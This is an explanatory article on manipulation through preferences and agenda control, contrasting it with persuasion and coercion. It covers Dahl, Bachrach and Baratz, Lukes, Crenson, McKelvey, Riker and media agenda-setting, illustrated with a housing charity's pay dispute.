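# Manipulation through preferences and agendas, and how it differs from legitimate persuasion

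## What is influence that works without argument?

Manipulation through preferences and agendas influences what people want, or which questions they get to decide, without argument or threats. A party leadership does this when it keeps an awkward tax off the conference programme, and an advertiser does it by making people ashamed of a three-year-old phone. American political scientists argued about this kind of influence in the 1960s and 1970s, while trying to establish who ran American cities. Philosophers took it up largely through questions about consent, since a patient's agreement to an operation may not count if the surgeon got it by manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), much of the recent interest comes from worry about online and other technological manipulation, including artificial intelligence.

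The difficulty throughout is that legitimate persuasion has the same visible result. Either way people change their minds, and afterwards they act willingly.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of the options. For example, a worker might prefer a pay rise to extra holiday. People can hold a preference without ever acting on it or mentioning it, so anyone who studies power by watching what people do can miss it. An agenda is the list of questions that a group will discuss or decide, in order. Most groups have a written agenda and an unwritten one, which consists of what everybody knows is worth bringing up. Someone who decides which questions or options come up, and in what order, has agenda control.

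Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess and reject. Coercion secures compliance by threatening a serious penalty. Reference works such as Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from both, but defining it as all other influence would include too much. People dress up for job interviews, and a good suit is poor evidence of what its wearer is like to work with, yet hardly anybody would call wearing one manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if manipulation covered everything except coercion and rational persuasion, and were always wrong, then rational persuasion would be the only morally acceptable form of influence.

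A workable definition has to be narrower. For now, we can define manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that interferes with how a person forms beliefs, desires or decisions. Philosophers disagree about what counts as interference, and their answers include trickery, pressure and bypassing reason. A medical case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Faden, Beauchamp and King illustrates the pressure answer. A doctor lets a patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, and she hasn't seriously threatened him, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her.

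### One pay claim, four ways to defeat it

Imagine a small housing charity where a committee of seven sets the pay. Its members are the manager, three trustees and three people the staff elect. The manager chairs the committee and writes its agenda. The staff want a 5 percent rise, but at the end of the year they don't have one. This could happen in at least four ways.

1. The manager outvotes them. The staff members propose the rise, argue for it, and lose by four votes to three.
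2. The manager keeps pay off every meeting's agenda. When people mention it in the corridor she tells them that the next meeting is full, and the one after that has to deal with the roof. Nobody ever votes.
3. The manager brings the staff to feel that asking is disloyal. She talks about the charity as a family, praises colleagues who "aren't in it for the money", and lets people know how hurt she was when somebody asked two years ago. By spring the staff are faintly ashamed of having had the idea.
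4. The manager shows them accurate accounts. The charity takes in £900,000 a year and spends £895,000, of which £600,000 goes on wages. A 5 percent rise would cost £30,000, there is £5,000 to spare, and there are no reserves. The staff check the figures with an outside bookkeeper and drop the claim.

When the manager wins the vote, the staff still want the pay rise and get to vote on it, but more people side with her. When she fills up the agenda, they still want the rise and would vote for it tomorrow, but they don't get the chance. Her talk of loyalty changes what they want, so they no longer wish to ask for the rise.

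Persuasion also changes what people want. Staff who have read the charity's accounts would still like more money, but they no longer want the charity to promise it. They changed their minds because of evidence that bears on the question and that they could have used to argue against the manager. Shame about disloyalty has no bearing on whether the charity can afford £30,000 or whether the staff have earned it.

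An outsider who could watch the staff but not read their minds would find a motion and a count in the minutes after the vote. After the year of crowded agendas, the outsider would find nothing about pay in the minutes, but would hear grumbling in the kitchen and perhaps see a sour email or two. After either the talk of loyalty or the accounts, there would be nothing in the minutes and no grumbling. In both cases the manager spoke to the staff and the staff stopped asking. Interviews may not help much, because few people say that their boss shamed them out of something. They say it wouldn't be right to ask as things are, and someone who had just read the accounts might say the same.

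Telling the two apart requires knowing what staff would do if the charity had more money. If it won a new grant of £50,000 a year, staff who had dropped the claim because of the accounts would presumably raise it again, while those who had learned to find asking shameful might well keep quiet.

Real cases are also less pure than these, and the presence of numbers or feeling doesn't settle which kind of influence is at work. Every figure in a set of accounts can be true while the manager leaves out an £80,000 reserve held in another fund, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merely selecting accurate information may manipulate. The same entry lists the guilt trip among the standard manipulative tactics, but allows that making people feel guilty may be fair if what they plan to do is seriously wrong. If a rise would force the charity to close its night shelter, some unease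 about asking for one is at least a response to a reason.

### Dahl's definition and the New Haven study

In the 1950s, two sociologists described small elites in control of American life, Floyd Hunter in Atlanta and C. Wright Mills in the country as a whole. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that neither had properly tested the claim. He also thought that the study of power lacked a usable definition, and he supplied one in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

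The last few words carry most of the weight. A man on a street corner who "commands" the traffic to keep to the right has no power over it, because the drivers would keep right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic left at a junction where it normally goes straight on does have power. Dahl turned the idea into a measure. Let w be something that A does and x the response. The amount of A's power is then

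M = P(x, given that A does w) − P(x, given that A does not do w).

In his example, a student has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. The professor coerces him by threatening to fail him if he doesn't read it, and the chance rises to about ninety-nine in a hundred. M is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If the threat hadn't changed the chance, M would be zero, and the professor would have had no power over the student's reading.

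In the charity example, with invented numbers, the staff might have a 10 percent chance of dropping their claim if left alone and a 90 percent chance after a season of talk about family. The manager's power over them would then be the difference, 0.8. If the accounts had the same effect, her power would also be 0.8. Dahl's definition therefore easily covers influence over wants, but it doesn't distinguish shaming from informing. Dahl wasn't trying to draw that distinction; he wanted to define the primitive notion behind power, influence and control, and he used the three words interchangeably for convenience.

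Four years later, Dahl published *Who Governs?* (1961), a field study of who actually governs a city where nearly every adult may vote but money, knowledge and standing are unequal. The city was New Haven, Connecticut, where in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property. Dahl examined decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. His central method, which the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005) quotes in *Power*, was to tally each person's successes and defeats in these decisions. Initiating a proposal that was adopted or vetoing someone else's counted as a success, and making a proposal that failed counted as a defeat. Dahl considered the people with the largest share of all the successes the most influential. They were different people in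 different areas, which led to the "pluralist" finding that no single elite ran New Haven.

The great merit of this method is that it can show a claim about power to be false. Dahl argued in 1958 that anyone who believes in a ruling elite must name the group, collect a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences went against other people's, and show that it regularly won. In New Haven, he rejected the popular theory that rich businessmen secretly ran the city. None of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for *Who Governs?* hinted at a cabal, and several years of investigation turned up no clue to one.

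Open conflict also provides evidence of what B would otherwise have done, which the definition depends on but nobody can observe. If two sides openly want different things and one wins, it is fairly safe to assume that the losers would have done what they said they wanted. Lukes says that conflict supplies this comparison "ready-made".

A researcher who applied the New Haven tally to the housing charity would record the vote as one success for the manager, who blocked a proposal, and one defeat for the staff members who made it. The year of the crowded agenda would have no entry, because the committee made no decision about pay. The years of the talk of loyalty and the accounts would have no entry either. A researcher who trusted the tally for those three years would conclude that pay was not an issue at the charity. Lukes makes a similar criticism of the New Haven study. Dahl concluded that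 practically any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman among the politically active, but he had studied groups that got a hearing and never looked at attempts that failed.

Dahl's 1957 definition of power includes influence over agendas and wants, as Lukes himself conceded in 2015. The early critics attacked the test of initiating and vetoing, one of six working measures of influence in the New Haven book. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist David Baldwin argues convincingly that the common criticism of Dahl's concept as too narrow puts the fault in the wrong place.

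Dahl's *Who Governs?* also states that leaders "also shape preferences", and calls the resulting ambiguities extremely difficult, probably impossible, to resolve at the time by direct evidence. It gives a reason to expect less of this shaping in a place like New Haven, because citizens can get information from more than one side when leaders disagree and compete for support. At the charity, for example, the talk of loyalty would be much harder to keep up if one trustee openly thought the staff underpaid. This is a serious argument, but it is about what is likely, and no tally of wins and losses can confirm it.

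### Three dimensions of power

The best-known replies to Dahl each added another way of exercising power. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also exercise power by keeping disputes off the agenda. They later defined a "nondecision" as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. In 1974 Lukes added the shaping of wants and beliefs so that no dispute arises. His test for this refers to people's "real interests", roughly what they would want if they could choose independently of the power that others hold over them. He called Dahl's view, Bachrach and Baratz's view and his own the one-, two- and three-dimensional views of power. Those names have stuck, although the blog post *Lukes on power* objects, with some justification, that "dimensions" suggests quantities that vary independently, when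 these look more like tools in a kit.

Each view covers the kinds of power covered by the one before it and adds another. The talk of loyalty counts as power only on the third view, and only if the staff would have wanted to press their claim had the manager left them alone. The accounts are harder to classify because Lukes is torn over whether rational persuasion is a form of power. One person causes another to think differently, which suggests that it is, but the other accepts the reasons for himself, so the reasons seem to be what changes his mind. Lukes saw no way to resolve this. He defines power as acting against someone's interests, however, and on that definition honest accounts that leave the staff no worse off don't count as power on any of the three views.

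| | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it looks | Who prevails in decisions on key issues | Those decisions, plus nondecisions that keep potential issues from coming up | All of that, plus control of the agenda without any particular decision, and the shaping of wants and beliefs |
| What conflict it needs | Open | Open or covert | Open, covert or latent |
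| What counts as interests | Policy preferences that people reveal by taking part in politics | Those preferences, plus the grievances of people outside the political system | Both, plus real interests |
| What it finds at the charity | The vote | The vote and the crowded agenda | The vote, the crowded agenda and the talk of loyalty |

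## How can someone win by keeping a question from being asked?

The charity manager who keeps pay off the agenda by filling it with other items gets the same result as one who wins the vote, but she needs no trustees on her side and never has to defend a refusal. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, of Bryn Mawr College, thought that Dahl's tally in New Haven had missed this way of winning. They argued this in a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power", extended the argument in "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963), and applied it to Baltimore in *Power and Poverty* (1970).

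Bachrach and Baratz argued that people exercise power both when they win disputes and when they build up values and procedures that limit public discussion to questions that can't hurt them. But they didn't side with the sociologists whom Dahl had criticised. Stone (2006) points out that they didn't defend Floyd Hunter's approach, which relied on people's reputations for power.

### The mobilisation of bias

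The argument builds on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea of the mobilisation of bias. He wrote in 1960 that every political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." The charity's committee could hardly work without rules about who may propose a motion and how much notice they must give. But if it requires written motions ten days ahead and meets at two in the afternoon, people who work nights at the shelter will find it harder to raise anything than people in the office, though perhaps nobody intended that.

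Bachrach and Baratz applied the term to values, beliefs and rituals, as well as procedures, that regularly benefit some people at the expense of others. They thought the beneficiaries were usually a minority, but that a bias can also serve a clear majority, and they cited the experience of opponents of the Vietnam War as an example.

One of their examples comes from *Small Town in Mass Society*, a study by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every question by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts. The administrators had decided to stay silent, but nobody else had decided anything about their complaints, so a tally like the one in New Haven would not include them.

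Fear of trouble can also restrain the people in charge. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, cites another episode from the same book, in which Springdale's Community Club pressed the village board to act. The board gave way once a measure had enough backing, because it wanted to avoid facing a rival slate of candidates.

### Where a demand can stop

In *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz define a nondecision as one that suppresses or thwarts a "latent or manifest" challenge. A latent challenge may not have been made yet, so their list of the points at which a demand can be stopped starts before anyone has spoken. New staff at the charity who hear that asking never gets anywhere may not bother to work out a figure. If they do, they may complain only in the kitchen. If someone submits a motion, the manager can keep it from the committee by ruling that pay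 is a matter for the trustees alone. And if the committee does vote for the 5 percent, she can insist on a review of job grades before anybody gets the money and let the review run for two years, though the minutes would show a success for the staff.

Sometimes a demand gets through despite all this, as Black Americans' demands in the South were doing in 1963. Bachrach and Baratz, writing that year, expected defenders of the existing order to respond by using the bias openly and consciously. That would put the bias at risk, because a rule that quietly keeps people out is easier to attack once someone has had to invoke it.

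They reported that the mayor and business leaders in Baltimore deflected poor Black residents' demands with appointments, task forces and some welfare measures. Lukes calls the study thin because it dealt mainly with individual decisions like these and largely ignored leaders' inactivity and "the sheer weight of institutions".

### Five ways to get compliance

People may stop asking for something for very different reasons. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished five ways one person can get their way with another. They called threats "power", which is confusing in a theory of power, so the table uses Lukes's term, "coercion".

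| Form | Why the other person complies | The crowded agenda at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | They fear losing something that matters more to them than what they would gain by refusing | The staff know the agenda is a pretext, but the manager decides whose contracts to renew |
| Influence | They defer to someone, without a threat and without finding the demand reasonable | The staff still think pay should come up, but follow a respected colleague who has let it drop |
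| Authority | The demand seems reasonable by their own values, or came from a procedure they accept | The staff agree that a chair sets the order of business and that the roof is urgent |
| Force | They don't comply, but lose the choice | The staff start to raise pay and the manager closes the meeting |
| Manipulation | They comply without recognising who is making a demand or exactly what it is | The staff believe that the agenda is simply full, and wait their turn |

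The same act can belong in several rows, depending on what the other person values and understands. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a sentry who shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" at an unarmed man in uniform. If the man stops because he believes that soldiers should obey sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry has exercised authority. If the man is a saboteur who charges the gate and is shot dead, the threat has failed and the sentry has used force. A third man walks on because he wants to die but can't bring himself to kill himself. They argue that this man has power over the sentry, because he gets himself shot by using the sentry's fear of being punished for neglecting his duty.

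Bachrach and Baratz use "influence" much more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They describe authority as agreement based on reason, so the staff who read honest accounts and dropped their claim would come under authority. Influence covers deference, as when an ambitious young man obeys his rich uncle because he admires wealthy men. If he obeys for the inheritance, it's coercion, and they admit that he may not know his own motive. They answer the complaint that their scheme requires mind-reading by saying that courts routinely infer intent from behaviour.

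They classed manipulation under force because it removes the choice between complying and refusing. Nobody can refuse a demand they don't know about. This covers much covert steering but leaves out manipulation in plain view. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor wouldn't count as manipulated, because he knows what she wants.

Bachrach and Baratz are also unclear about whether manipulation needs a manipulator. In one passage, they write that the manipulator "seeks to disguise" the nature and source of the demand. But their example is a Southern town obeying a court's order to desegregate. Officials comply because they fear prosecution, moderates because they accept the ruling or the court's right to make it, and others because they care about their standing among people they respect. Most white residents conform with little awareness that there is an issue. Bachrach and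 Baratz call this manipulation, although nobody in the example has disguised anything. They also write that manipulation involves a conflict of values, but their table lists it as involving none. If unawareness is enough, following a fashion could be manipulation, so it seems better to keep the disguise in the definition.

### Which silences count?

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who shared Dahl's approach, objected in 1963 that research on things that don't happen has no stopping point, because every event has infinitely many alternatives that didn't occur. Polsby saw two ways to choose which of them matter. A researcher could take the outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and didn't get, but if people were openly pursuing those, the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of detecting them. Or an outsider could pick outcomes without considering what residents wanted,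 but then the findings would depend on the outsider's opinions.

That leaves out what people want but don't openly pursue, like the school administrators' grievances in Springdale. Bachrach and Baratz answered in 1963 that although nobody can see a nondecision, researchers can see an unresolved complaint and the values and procedures that bear on it. In 1970 they set a stricter test, requiring the researcher to find people whom the bias disadvantages and show that they have grievances, either overt ones that are already political issues or covert ones that aren't. If nobody has any, the researcher must presume genuine consensus. Lukes rejects that presumption, but requiring a grievance does solve the problem of infinitely many non-events, because most things that fail to happen leave nobody with one.

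Finding the grievances is difficult. Wolfinger reports that Bachrach and Baratz saw little use in questioning the people concerned directly, since those responsible might be unaware or secretive and the losers too absorbed in their defeat. They had a sample survey of Baltimore residents, but he found that they hardly mentioned its results.

A grievance that nobody voices also isn't necessarily a nondecision. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that it may be rational for individuals to stay out of collective action, because their own effort is so unlikely to benefit them. Fifty tenants can all resent a broken lift and each leave it to somebody else to write a letter. Wolfinger also argues that a theory of how people would behave if left alone can't settle whether a nondecision occurred, because when people behave differently, someone may have exercised power over them or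 the theory may be wrong.

The New Haven evidence shows how hard it is to interpret silence. Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission, which included leading businessmen and never objected to his redevelopment proposals. Dahl took this as part of the evidence that business didn't control the programme. Critics suspected that Lee had proposed only what the businessmen would accept. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, replied that the commission came to be seen as under the mayor's control. He adds that by 1966 New Haven scored $790.25 per head on a measure of the size of urban renewal programmes, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. Lee wasn't timid, but the size of the programme doesn't show that he defied business, because businessmen may have liked large redevelopment schemes.

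In *Comment*, a reply to Wolfinger, Frey (1971) suggests a two-phase method. The researcher first establishes, from theory or by comparison with other places, that people in this position would normally try to get what they want, and then looks for the particular mechanism that stopped them. Both phases are necessary.

### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes at length, the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He found that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population fully explained the pattern.

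He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary, the city owed its prosperity to the company, and a strong party organisation ran its politics. East Chicago had several steel companies, and it had no strong party organisation when it passed its pollution law.

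US Steel seldom had to do anything. On Crenson's account, people in Gary didn't raise the issue of air pollution for years because they anticipated how the company might react. Bachrach and Baratz had discussed such anticipated reactions in 1963. A president who sends Congress only the bills it's likely to pass will appear to win every time, even though he is deferring to Congress. In Gary the deference went further, since for a long time nobody proposed anything. When campaigners did take up the issue, US Steel's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. One campaigner recalled, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" Pollution became an issue largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and even then, Crenson argued, the company influenced the content of the law without acting.

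A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, particularly when they differ in both industry and parties, so Crenson tested his findings using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about the issue. Strong parties generally held it back too, because clean air doesn't supply the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson explained that the party would then try to bargain for influence with industry.

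Clean air is a collective good: everybody in the city gets it or nobody does. A few firms bear the costs and have a strong reason to resist, while the benefits are spread so thinly that hardly anyone will fight for them. The interviews also suggested that people tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern, whereas attention to one collective issue tended to bring attention to others. Crenson concluded that campaigners who promote one issue may push others off the agenda. If he is right, a city's leaders could keep pollution off the agenda by talking constantly about new factories, without mentioning pollution or stopping anyone else from mentioning it.

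The comparison with East Chicago is much better evidence than the Baltimore study, because it suggests what Gary might have done. Lukes thinks it justifies both claiming that people would otherwise have acted and identifying what prevented them. He assumes that Gary's residents would rather not be poisoned, provided that cleaner air didn't cost them their jobs. That's a big condition in a city built by one company, and some residents may have stayed silent because they weighed smoke against wages and chose the wages. East Chicago also depended on steel and still acted thirteen years earlier, but it had several steel companies and so had less to fear from any one of them.

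A reputation for power doesn't always work, either. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which informants identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of these men favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped employers from requiring union membership. But they were afraid to support it publicly, and it was defeated.

### Deliberate suppression and general bias

Even good evidence like Crenson's doesn't settle what counts as a nondecision. Wolfinger complained that under the 1970 definition, a decision-maker seems to make one every time he wins. The Baltimore examples support his complaint. Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on task forces as nondecisions. They even included the main business association's warm support for racial integration because, they argued, it helped maintain the split between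 middle-class and militant Black residents. If both resisting a group and helping it can be nondecisions, an observer can find them almost anywhere.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, identified a deeper confusion in Bachrach and Baratz's work, which put covert suppression of an issue and general bias under one heading. Someone who covertly suppresses an issue is acting against particular people, whereas a general bias need not target anyone and can even work against those in charge. For example, the charity's ten-day rule would also stop a manager who missed the deadline with an urgent proposal. By 1970, Bachrach and Baratz were calling every nondecision a decision, while adding that simply supporting the established process tends to have the same effect.

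In their reply, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself. He had claimed both that such acts could be observed through ordinary decision-making analysis and that they were unobservable because they were non-events. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't distinguish suppression from bias. Bachrach and Baratz also conceded that their idea of an interest was probably too narrow to analyse cases in which nobody seems to dissent.

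Debnam's distinction matters for manipulation because an unintended bias can do as much damage as a plot, but it has no manipulator, and the remedy is to change the rules. Debnam held that a city's inaction bears on community power only if someone intended it. Gary is a hard case by that test. The executives who nodded along may have been stalling on purpose, but a campaigner's memory of them is weak evidence of that. Crenson's findings are much stronger evidence that US Steel's position kept the issue down than that the company intended this.

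*Power and Poverty* also defines a nondecision as an attempt to prevent an issue from reaching the point of decision, which avoids some of this trouble. Frey noticed that this definition would count failed attempts, which he found inconsistent with the authors' other formulations. But it has the advantage of excluding a manager who lets the committee vote and wins, and it requires somebody to have tried something.

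The basic criticism of the New Haven method survives all these objections. In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger agreed that researchers who attend only to open conflict miss many exercises of power. He said he knew of nobody who disputed this, and that Dahl had counted proposals adopted without opposition. But counting those would still miss the staff's pay claim, because it never became a proposal.

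A researcher can't infer that somebody suppressed an issue just because nobody in a city is raising it. A claim of deliberate suppression needs evidence of who wanted the question raised, who stopped it and how. At the charity, that evidence might be three emails asking for pay to go on the agenda, the manager's replies that the meeting was full, and minutes showing that the meeting ended forty minutes early.

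## How far can an agenda change the outcome if nobody's wants change?

Keeping a question off the agenda takes repeated effort and tends to leave evidence, such as emails asking to add pay to the agenda. A chair can sometimes be just as effective by letting every option come to a vote and choosing only the order of the votes.

Suppose the housing charity receives a one-off £30,000. The committee can pay it out as a staff bonus (A), mend the roof (B) or put it in reserve (C). The three staff members vote together, as do the three trustees, so we can treat each group as one voter. The manager is the third voter. Any two of these three voters make a majority of the seven-person committee.

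| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff | A (bonus) | B (roof) | C (reserve) |
| 2. Trustees | B (roof) | C (reserve) | A (bonus) |
| 3. Manager | C (reserve) | A (bonus) | B (roof) |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whatever the committee picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785.

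Now let the committee hold two votes. Two options compete, and the winner faces the one left over.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C (reserve) |
| B against C | B | B against A | A (bonus) |
| C against A | C | C against B | B (roof) |

The option left out of the first vote always wins. The manager wants the reserve, so she makes the first vote a choice between the bonus and the roof. Everybody votes honestly, and nobody's preferences change.

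The staff could prevent this by looking ahead. If the bonus wins the first vote, it will lose to the reserve, which they like least. If they vote for the roof instead, the roof will go on to beat the reserve, which is the manager's worst result. But a manager who expects tactical voting can put the roof against the reserve first and save the bonus for last. The trustees then see that the roof would lose to the bonus, which they like least, so they vote for the reserve, and it goes on to beat the bonus. The manager can still get what she wants, but she has to guess correctly how people will vote.

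All this depends on a cycle. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of those produce a cycle, which would be one case in eighteen if every combination were equally likely. If one option instead beats each of the others head to head, no order of pairwise votes can defeat it. A chair who dislikes that option has to keep it off the list, which is a nondecision of the kind discussed earlier.

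### McKelvey's theorem

A budget has far more than three possible versions, because every line can go up or down. Suppose the charity's night shelter, advice desk and repairs team share £30,000 equally, and each has a delegate who cares only about their own service's funding. A chair then puts three proposals to the delegates, one at a time.

| | Shelter | Advice | Repairs | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
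| Starting point | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | |
| First proposal | £15,000 | £15,000 | £0 | Shelter, advice |
| Second proposal | £16,000 | £0 | £1,000 | Shelter, repairs |
| Third proposal | £0 | £1,000 | £2,000 | Advice, repairs |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. At the end, £27,000 is unspent and all three services are worse off than they were at the start.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies can vary in two or more respects, a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other, however extreme. He treated policies as points on a map and assumed that each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to his or her own ideal point. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that a chair who knows everyone's preferences can therefore lead voters to almost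 any outcome. The exception is a map with a central point that no other point can beat. Such a point exists only if the voters are almost perfectly balanced around it, so that every line that splits them evenly passes through it.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences. A chair can reach virtually any outcome, even when there is an alternative that everybody prefers. In the three-option cycle, the chair has only three outcomes to choose from.

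A chair's power has limits, and McKelvey recognised most of those that Feld and colleagues list. To control the outcome, the chair has to know what every voter wants. Voters must also be willing to switch for tiny gains, and they must not foresee later votes or make deals with one another. The delegate for the shelter, for example, would probably not have accepted an extra £1,000 in the second vote if he had known about the third.

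Voters also get much protection from a simple rule. British and American parliamentary procedure normally includes the status quo in the final vote, so a proposal can pass only if a majority prefers it to the status quo. At the charity, the third proposal would lose to the original equal shares by three votes to none. Under this rule, the chair does best by picking her favourite of the proposals that can beat the status quo and offering it as the only alternative.

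Even without that rule, moving a group away from the centre is harder than the theorem might suggest. Feld and colleagues use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the voters evenly, to measure how far a group is from having an unbeatable point. The smaller the yolk, the more successive votes a chair needs to move the group outwards. The series may also have to swing wildly back and forth across the map, which members would probably notice.

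Tactical voting is a less reliable defence. Earlier theorists found that it greatly reduced a chair's power, but they assumed that the winner of each vote goes on to face the next option. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that committees and legislatures, notably the US Congress, often vote in other ways. If a chair can use every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda has more influence than those theorists found, even over tactical voters.

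### Heresthetic

The political scientist William Riker thought that much of politics worked like this. He coined the word "heresthetic", from the Greek for choosing, for the art of winning by restructuring the choice, which includes controlling the agenda, voting tactically and raising a new issue that divides the other side. A 2002 review of Iain McLean's book *Rational Choice and British Politics* (2001) contrasts heresthetic with rhetoric, the art of persuasion. Someone using heresthetic changes the question so that people with their existing views come over to the winning side.

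*The art of political manipulation* (Riker, 1986) tells twelve stories of such manipulation. One comes from a letter by the Roman senator Pliny the Younger. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently, and nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or killed him on his own orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny proposed to release them, another senator to banish them to an island, and another to execute them. The supporters of banishment and execution sat together so that they could outvote the supporters of release. Pliny demanded that the Senate count the three groups separately.

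Suppose that out of 100 senators, 40 wanted acquittal, 35 banishment and 25 execution. (Pliny gives no figures.) Acquittal would win with 40 votes if the Senate counted the three groups separately, but lose by 60 to 40 if it counted the last two together. *The Suspicious Death of Consul Afranius Dexter and the Chaotic Trial* (Hansley, 2025) quotes a translation in which acquittal had more support than either of the other proposals. This makes much better sense of the story than the translation on Roman Letters, in which far more senators supported acquittal than the other two proposals "put together". Acquittal would then have won by either method, so Pliny would have had no reason to worry about which one the Senate used.

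Pliny got the procedure he wanted but still lost. The senator who had proposed execution withdrew his motion and supported banishment instead, apparently because he feared that acquittal would otherwise win. His followers joined him, and banishment won. As far as the letter shows, hardly anyone had changed their mind about what the freedmen deserved.

The manipulation in this case didn't depend on a cycle. With the invented numbers, banishment would have beaten either rival head to head if the senators at each extreme ranked it second. Pliny couldn't have stopped it by reordering pairwise votes, so he challenged the method of counting. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, whom McLean's *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009) describes as an enemy of Riker's programme, argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare and that Riker's historical examples of them don't hold up. Even if Mackie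 is right, plenty of heresthetic remains possible, because it doesn't always depend on cycles.

Riker also tells a story about the 1858 Senate race in Illinois. Abraham Lincoln asked Stephen Douglas whether settlers could lawfully keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Douglas would lose votes in Illinois if he said no, and the Southern Democrats whose support he needed to become president if he said yes. He said yes and kept his seat, but in 1860 his party split and Lincoln won the presidency. On Riker's reading, Lincoln gained by making a division among Democrats impossible to ignore, without persuading any of them. But Douglas had given much the same answer before, so the question alone can hardly have split the party.

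### The flying club

Stories about clever politicians are weak evidence, because nobody can rerun the vote with a different agenda. Charles Plott and Michael Levine had the chance to design an agenda themselves when their large flying club was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine report that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members, including the two men, had opinions about the remaining options, and the club's views were strong and conflicting.

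Plott and Levine broke the club's decision into a series of votes, each of which eliminated some of the possible fleets. This gives whoever designs the votes some control. If the first vote is on whether to have six planes or seven, a member who wants a seventh plane only if it is large has to vote before knowing its size. Some members will vote for whichever side still includes their favourite fleet, and others will vote to rule out the fleet they least want. A designer who can predict how members will vote can choose questions that favour a particular fleet. The club ended up with the fleet that Plott and Levine wanted.

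The group might have chosen that fleet anyway, so Plott and Levine also tested agendas in the laboratory, where experimenters can give members known preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, a group's decision can apparently be controlled through the agenda alone, but they didn't yet know where that range ended.

One worry about the earlier laboratory experiments was that committee members could hardly talk to each other, which members of real committees do all the time. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, designed a new experiment to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose. This is good evidence that ordinary conversation doesn't remove the effect, though members of a laboratory group have no history together and little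 reason to suspect the agenda.

### From votes to attention

Most people never vote on a list that someone has ordered, but they do follow the news, and editors decide every day which problems to put at the top. Researchers use the term "salience" for the importance people give an issue compared with other issues.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether voters see issues as more important when the news gives them more prominence. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on. They also analysed the campaign coverage in nine news sources that served the town. Across five issues, including foreign policy and law and order, the correlation between an issue's prominence in major news items and its importance to voters was 0.967,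 where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. It compares only five issues and describes the voters as a group, so it doesn't show that any individual voter's priorities followed the news he or she had read. It also can't show whether the coverage or the voters' concern came first. Editors may have covered law and order because their readers were already worried about it, or riots and rising crime may have alarmed both editors and readers.

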